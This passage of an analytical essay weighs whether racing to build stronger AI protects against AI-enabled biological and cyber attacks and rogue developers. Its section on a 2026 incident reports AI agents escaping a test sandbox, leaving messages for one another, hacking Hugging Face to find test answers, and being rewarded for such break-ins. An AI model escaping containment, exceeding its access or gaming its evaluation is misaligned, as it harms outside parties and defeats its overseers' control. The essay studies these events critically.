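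However, the model only produced plans, which might not work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of a later exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The main defences differ a good deal in how much they depend on AI of this kind:

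| Defence | How it works | Does it need a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Companies check orders and customers | No, though specialised AI helps to test it |
| Protective equipment | Respirators keep people from breathing in a pathogen | No |
| Air cleaning | Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill germs indoors | No |
| Wastewater monitoring | Laboratories look for pathogens in sewage | No, though AI may help to recognise unfamiliar ones |
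| Stockpiles | Governments buy vaccines, drugs and equipment in advance | No |
| Vaccine and drug design | Scientists choose a molecule to test | Sometimes, mainly for poorly understood pathogens |

The first five need money and organisation much more than intelligence. In March 2020, for example, the US stockpile held roughly 1 per cent of the masks that officials thought a severe year-long pandemic would require. Its managers knew how to buy masks, but they had not properly replaced the ones they handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic.

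Several of these defences also work without anyone knowing what the next pathogen will be. A good air filter removes engineered viruses as effectively as natural ones. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples taken over time and look for any sequence that is increasing exponentially, whether or not it comes from a known pathogen. Air filters and sewage monitoring are also of almost no use to an attacker.

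### Two days of design and eleven months of everything else

The case for frontier AI looks most natural in vaccine design, so it matters how much time design takes. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is one of the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Make a batch and prepare the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
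| Run early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Run the large trial and get authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |
| Fully vaccinate half of US adults, with all makers' vaccines | 18 December to 25 May 2021 | 158 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days before its authorisation, and 500 days passed before half of American adults had full protection. A perfect design model would have brought the vaccine forward by two days at most. Halving the time spent on trials would have saved 138 days, and AI can shorten trials a little by choosing sites or analysing data. But researchers still have to wait for volunteers to develop immunity, for some of them to catch the disease, and for side effects to appear.

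This example understates how much AI could help. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the messenger-RNA method. HIV, by contrast, still has no vaccine after four decades of work. Suppose that designing a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen took a year without AI and a week with it, and that the other steps before authorisation still took 340 days. AI would then cut the total from 705 days to 347. Such an enormous benefit is a good reason to want better biological AI.

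Even then, people would have to get through nearly a year without a vaccine. Two moderately effective defences that are ready on the first day could do more than an excellent vaccine that arrives on day 347. If each infected person infects two others, new infections double with every round. A measure that prevents 30 per cent of infections, such as widespread use of respirators, lowers the number each person infects from 2 to 1.4. A second, independent measure that is equally effective, such as cleaner indoor air, lowers it to 0.98, and the outbreak begins to shrink.

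The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It uses AI, but much of its plan depends on work that people do before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready. Governments can fund all of that work now, without waiting for better AI models.

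### Whether safeguards can contain the danger

Supporters of faster development can reply that differential access already controls the danger. If the safeguards on closed models work, each new model helps defenders but not attackers.

Anthropic follows this approach in biology as it does in hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable with its strong biology safeguards. These safeguards also hinder defenders. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 per cent in August, because it had been turning away too much harmless work. It continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology, which some vaccine researchers need.

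It is less clear how well the safeguards work against a determined user. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. The participants used models from 2025, and companies have since added stronger filters. But a filter that stops novices may be less effective against a scientist who can describe a plausible research project, and a skilled user may be more dangerous.

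People can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models. About five months after Mythos 5 launched, one such model matched it at attacking networks. This does not show that the model would match it in biology, and developers can exclude dangerous biological data from training. But users might later train a model on some of that data, and not every developer will exclude it.

Some developers now judge their own models by what others have already released. Before releasing its model Beam, the American company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant. The participants relied only on the model they were given, so the trial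 could not show how either model compares with the internet. This approach also lets the danger grow in small steps if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable.

Specialised biological models are mostly outside this system. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues judged that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools used to require some expertise, but general-purpose agents can now run them for a user who types requests in plain English. Bengio and colleagues say there is little research on how much this helps novices.

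Safeguards on closed models are therefore most useful for gaining time. They would gain less if faster progress at the frontier also helped open-weight developers catch up, as it seems to have done in hacking. Defenders can use the time to fix particular flaws in software, but in biology they usually don't know which pathogen to prepare for. Even after it knew, Moderna needed more than eleven months for its vaccine. If the lag were about seven months, as it was for hacking after Mythos Preview, a government could stockpile respirators and improve the air in its hospitals before attackers caught up, but it could not count on having a new vaccine.

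## Rogue developers and the proposal to counter AI with stronger AI

In the earlier cases, attackers mostly used AI that somebody else had built. A rogue developer builds or releases the dangerous system, which in the worst case is more intelligent than any person and under nobody's control. Software patches and respirators might do little against a system that could keep inventing new attacks.

The strongest form of the defence argument starts with rogue developers. Knowledge of how to train AI keeps spreading, and the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Somebody will eventually build a dangerous system without safeguards, and no law will stop everyone who might do so. People can't outthink a system much cleverer than they are, but another AI might be able to, so careful developers need to have a stronger, well-behaved system first.

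Leopold Aschenbrenner, Yoshua Bengio and Mark Zuckerberg have each published a version of this argument. They disagree about who should have the stronger system and how far ahead it should be.

### A long lead, a network of laboratories, or more computing power

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to be far ahead in AI. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to fit a century of military research into less than a decade, and says some of the new weapons might be cheap enough for terrorists. He thinks the US government will have to take charge of the work, and that its first priority should be defence, including against "rogue superintelligence projects". His case is mostly about China, though, and rogue developers are a small part of it.

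He argues that a developer with a two-year lead could stop for six months at the most dangerous stage to work on safety and still be 18 months ahead, whereas a developer with a two-month lead would not have time to pause. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against spreading the technology. On the Situational Awareness website, he calls the hope of an earlier safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

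Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful AI. Later that year, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), he proposed defensive AI as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed. He argued that it could fail because some countries may have weak rules, companies and armies may skimp on safety to compete, and terrorists will ignore the rules. If an enemy is smarter than humans, he wrote, it seems logical to use help that is smarter than humans too.

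Under Bengio's conditions, independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would do the research, mostly with public money, and a multilateral body would set their rules. The laboratories could not use their AI to seek military or economic dominance. They would keep their methods secret from outsiders but share them with one another, so that if one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI at least as capable to oppose it. Bengio also warned that nobody yet knew how to build an AI that was guaranteed to be safe.

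Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his version of the argument in a July 2024 letter defending the release of open-weight models. Its central claim, quoted by TIME, is that if everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. But a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

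He returned to the argument on 10 August 2026 in a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In 2024 he had expected greater computing power to be enough for defenders whose models were only equal to the attackers'. He now wrote that defenders would also have more advanced models "in some cases". To provide this head start, he proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems.

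The same day, Meta announced it was publishing the parameters of a new model, Muse Glimmer. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that a version of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks, and that Meta's board would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Meta has a commercial reason to favour this theory, because it had struggled to keep up with rivals that sell access to closed models.

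The three plans are hard to combine. Aschenbrenner wants one coalition to be far ahead, Bengio wants several laboratories to be level with one another, and Zuckerberg thinks it is dangerous for anyone to be far ahead. Open release would give away the lead that Aschenbrenner's plan relies on, and a two-year lead would itself be a threat if safety depends on balance.

### Whether more computing power is enough

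Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender has to get lucky every time. The size of this problem depends on how many targets there are. Suppose an attacker tries 100 targets, and each resists with a probability of 0.99. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37 per cent. The chance that at least one falls is therefore

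1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent

More resources help, but it takes a lot of them. Suppose, generously, that a defender with ten times the resources cuts each target's chance of falling to a tenth:

| Defender's resources | Chance that a given target falls | At least one of 100 falls | At least one of 1,000 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
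| 100 times | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker who can reach ten times as many targets cancels a tenfold increase in the defender's resources. AI makes it easy for attackers to expand their reach this way.

The calculation assumes that the targets fail independently. If all 100 run software with the same flaw, the chance of any failing might be only 1 per cent, but they would all fail together. The expected number of losses is one in both cases. Which case is worse depends on the harm. A country can cope with one hacked company more easily than with 100 at once, but a single release of a contagious pathogen may be enough for a disaster.

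For superior resources to be enough, at least five things would have to be true:

- The defenders' computing power protects the targets that attackers choose, including small ones.
- More computing power reliably makes an attack less likely to succeed.
- Society can survive and repair the damage from attacks that still succeed.
- Attackers can't make up for having fewer chips by using them better or stealing more.
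- The defenders' AI does what the defenders want.

Ordinary cybercrime comes closest to meeting these conditions, but the small hospitals and councils described earlier fail the first, because nobody defends them with as much computing power as a government has. Biological weapons don't meet the third condition. Zuckerberg's essay deals with them mainly by other means, such as controlling dangerous materials and approving treatments faster. He also observes that few people have made such weapons although it has been possible for decades, and says policy should change if harmful cases appear. With a contagious agent, however, the first harmful case could already be catastrophic.

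Zuckerberg himself supplies the best argument against the fourth condition. He writes that an AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity. A project with a share s of the world's computing power would then match everyone else combined when

100 × s = 1 − s

which gives a share of just under 1 per cent. If that is possible, the side with the most chips can lose to a side with very few.

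He answers that several companies should reach self-improvement at about the same time and build enough capacity to keep up while still using most of it for their customers. But the Meta essay also says that a self-improving AI is by definition pursuing its own goals. The protection against one such system would therefore be several more of them. These would be held in check by a majority of computing power, which by his own example might not be enough.

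### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue developers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rather deny rogue actors dangerous AI capabilities than try to outmatch them. Their three-part plan borrows from the way governments keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. First, governments would record where advanced AI chips are, license their export and check that buyers still have them. Chips could also carry features that stop them working if they are moved to an unapproved place. Second, AI companies would guard model parameters against thieves and disloyal staff. Third, the companies would build safeguards into their models and check the identity of customers who want dangerous capabilities.

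Denial works best against a large rogue developer. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide and needs chips from very few suppliers. Denial also partly avoids the arithmetic above, since an attacker who never gets the capability can't try 100 targets.

The amount of hardware needed for a dangerous capability keeps shrinking, which is why Toner thinks permanent denial will fail. If a capability needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will need about 98 in ten years. Inspectors can keep track of a few hundred giant data centres, but not every site with 98 chips. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards also takes far fewer chips than developing the original did.

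Zuckerberg objects that restricting what people can do with AI centralises control and leaves small organisations without the tools to protect themselves. But he supports export controls on chips, so he accepts restrictions when they target foreign laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the hands-off approach, whose supporters say that open release is safe because AI favours defence. The evidence so far doesn't support that claim for software, and suggests that AI favours attack in biology.

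Denial could still be worthwhile even if it gained only several years. It needs no new frontier model and gives attackers nothing. But governments would be licensing the leading developers to continue, so denial offers no protection if the danger comes from one of them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) addresses the same worry with a more extreme remedy. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his main thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s find that anybody can make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials such as glass and metal. Cities could not survive for long, because in any large population a few people would use one.

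The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives, including destructive ones. An AI system that let anyone design a plague would be a "black ball", meaning a technology that by default brings about such devastation.

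If mass destruction became that easy, preventing it would require watching everyone. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers respond within minutes to anything suspicious. He describes what stability might require in such a world but does not recommend building the system now. He also discusses the danger that a government would use it for tyranny.

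Surveillance also faces Miotti's problem. One in ten million of the world's roughly six billion adults is 600 people. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 600, a surveillance system would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each one. It would also have to cover every country, since an attacker would need only one refuge. The American phone-record programme, which collected far less about each person, never clearly stopped an attack.

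The other difficulty is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. The forecasts of nuclear terrorism after 2001 show how easily people can turn a frightening possibility into a confident prediction. Bostrom could answer that waiting for proof is no use if the proof would be the destruction of civilisation. This is a good reason to prepare for particular dangers, but it doesn't show that we need worldwide surveillance, which would itself be seriously dangerous. At least while dangerous AI still needs large data centres, watching those centres for rogue developers is far less intrusive than watching everyone.

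### The Hugging Face intrusion

The last of the five conditions, that the defenders' AI does what they want, failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards, during a test of their hacking ability. It later added that the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to sell. According to the company's later technical report, the prototype did most of the damage.

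The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, where the agents could fetch the software they needed only from an internal store. OpenAI gives this sequence in the technical report:

- May: agents in separate training tasks began leaving messages for one another in the software store. By 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed disallowed access.
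- 27 June: a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run. They decided that they did not need to stop it.
- 4 July: heavy activity by the agents knocked the store offline. The next day staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it.
- 7 July: after repairs, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- 8 July: agents began getting out to the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, using passwords they had found online and flaws they had discovered.
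- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI, investigating an alert from the day before, realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code, looking for the answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing it, had broken into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

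OpenAI was not a rogue developer by any normal standard. It had built an isolated environment, and it ran the test to learn what safeguards its models needed. It calls the case the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents, and admits that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

The company's main defence is that its customers use a different set-up. In preliminary experiments afterwards, the standard instructions and software in its products made models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the test. A second AI that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are useful, but developers have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The least restrained version of each new model therefore exists inside the company that built it, usually before anyone outside knows about it.

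Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agents before OpenAI worked out whose they were. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the company's staff turned to a Chinese AI model running on their own machines. A defender evidently doesn't always need a model as strong as the attacker's. Zuckerberg also cites the case in favour of open models. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents had been inside for about two days and, by OpenAI's account, had already got what they were after. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, which a hostile developer's system might do.

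OpenAI expects criminals to copy these groups of agents and use them on purpose. It drew the usual conclusion of the defence argument, that strong models must help security teams find and fix weaknesses first. The forecast is plausible and the advice to use AI in defence is sensible, but neither is a reason to build the next model sooner. OpenAI itself responded by adding strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and shutting the prototype down.

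The intrusion was one of several similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before announcing it, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable".

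### When the careful developer is the danger

Employees at two leading companies have similar worries. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on 24 November 2026 that many of them no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

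In response, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. In his essay, Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which laboratories keep powerful models for themselves, because no other system can then check them, but releasing a model that its own makers can't control would not be much safer.

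The intrusion and the employees' doubts both suggest a gap in the defence argument, which needs AI that is both stronger than a rogue developer's and well behaved. The leading companies can apparently make AI that strong before they can make it behave well. A hospital, for example, can't use a model to guard its network if the model might break into someone else's.

A supporter can reply that a rogue developer would still be worse. OpenAI investigated, published an embarrassing account and shut the model down, none of which a criminal would do. That is true, but the comparison also has to include the possibility that the careful developer's extra effort creates the first disaster. In rough terms, building the stronger defensive system sooner is worthwhile only if

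r × f > d

where r is the chance of a catastrophe caused by a rogue developer, f is the share of that chance which the defensive system would remove, and d is the added chance that the defensive project causes a catastrophe itself. Suppose r is 10 per cent and f is one half. The project is then worthwhile if it adds less than 5 percentage points of risk. If careful work keeps d at 3 points and haste raises it to 6, the same project goes from helpful to harmful. Nobody can measure these quantities well. The events of 2026 are still a reason to raise one's estimate of d, and they say very little about r.

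Bengio proposes having several laboratories of equal ability, so that if one loses control of its AI, the others can oppose it. Suppose there are five, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system in a given period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about one in three million, so a rogue system would almost certainly face opposition. But the chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single laboratory. The extra risk is worth taking if the other laboratories can reliably stop a rogue system, but not if the first failure does irreversible harm.

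The failures may not be independent either. Bengio wants the laboratories to share their advances, which would keep them equal but could give them the same hidden defects. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, so the problem was not limited to one company.

### Racing and the time for safety

A race takes away time that developers need to make their own systems safe. It also spreads the technology faster to the people the race was supposed to guard against, because other developers learn from each new model.

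Aschenbrenner replies that a long lead, two years in his example, would give the leader time to spend on safety. Zuckerberg, however, says that rivals copy innovations within months, and calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". In hacking, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 arrived about seven months after Mythos Preview, which is also well short of two years. A leader seven months ahead that paused for six months would have a one-month lead left.

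The leader would also have to be willing to give up lead time for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over its software store, which suggests that the pressure to keep going was still strong. Aschenbrenner's plan also relied heavily on government control and far better security, so that rivals could not steal the results, and racing without those protections would be a different plan. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026) that the laboratories had not merged into a national project and that the United States had loosened its export controls.

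Better security could lengthen a developer's lead without faster development. If the leading developer is seven months ahead and protecting its secrets better adds five months, it gains as much time for safety work as it would by finishing five months sooner without its rivals speeding up. It also avoids giving those rivals a better model to copy.

Zuckerberg argues instead that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead. But he also defends distillation as part of the freedom to learn from anything you can observe. If rivals can freely copy a model this way, releasing it sooner helps them catch up sooner. He accepts that when American companies are more than a few months ahead, it may be safer to take extra time to address new risks. His view of the value of a lead is therefore fairly close to Aschenbrenner's, but they disagree about who should hold it.

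### A single well-armed defender

An AI strong enough to stop every rogue developer could also overpower almost anyone else. Bengio warned that a few people in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, and that limiting dangerous research to a few laboratories could itself threaten democracy.

Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will hold this power, and that an elected government is a better choice than a company's chief executive. Democracies already own weapons that could destroy their citizens, and constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept those weapons in check. The special governance arrangements of AI laboratories, in his view, failed the first time anyone tested them. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's most important officials.

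This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to private companies, but Aschenbrenner himself gives a reason to worry about governments controlling it. He fears that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings, because the machines would always obey. An elected leader with the same machines would also not need the cooperation of officers who might refuse an illegal order. Courts and elections would remain, but they too rely on people willing to enforce their decisions.

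Bengio's network would be harder to seize, because if one democracy fell, the others would have AI of similar strength. But several governments would have to agree on rules, funding and emergency use. Secrecy also makes the laboratories hard for the public to supervise. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to work on safer kinds of AI, but one organisation can't provide the mutual checks he described.

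Zuckerberg would prevent a monopoly by giving everyone powerful AI. Aschenbrenner objects that this hands the most dangerous weapons to every rogue state and terrorist group, and he would openly release only models a couple of years behind the most advanced ones. Another problem with Zuckerberg's plan is that, as Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told TIME in 2024, "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". If the side with more computing power can check the side with less, an authoritarian government can use the same advantage against dissidents, and a rich country can use it against a poor one. Meta and the other large AI companies would also still own much of the computing power that everyone's personal AI ran on.
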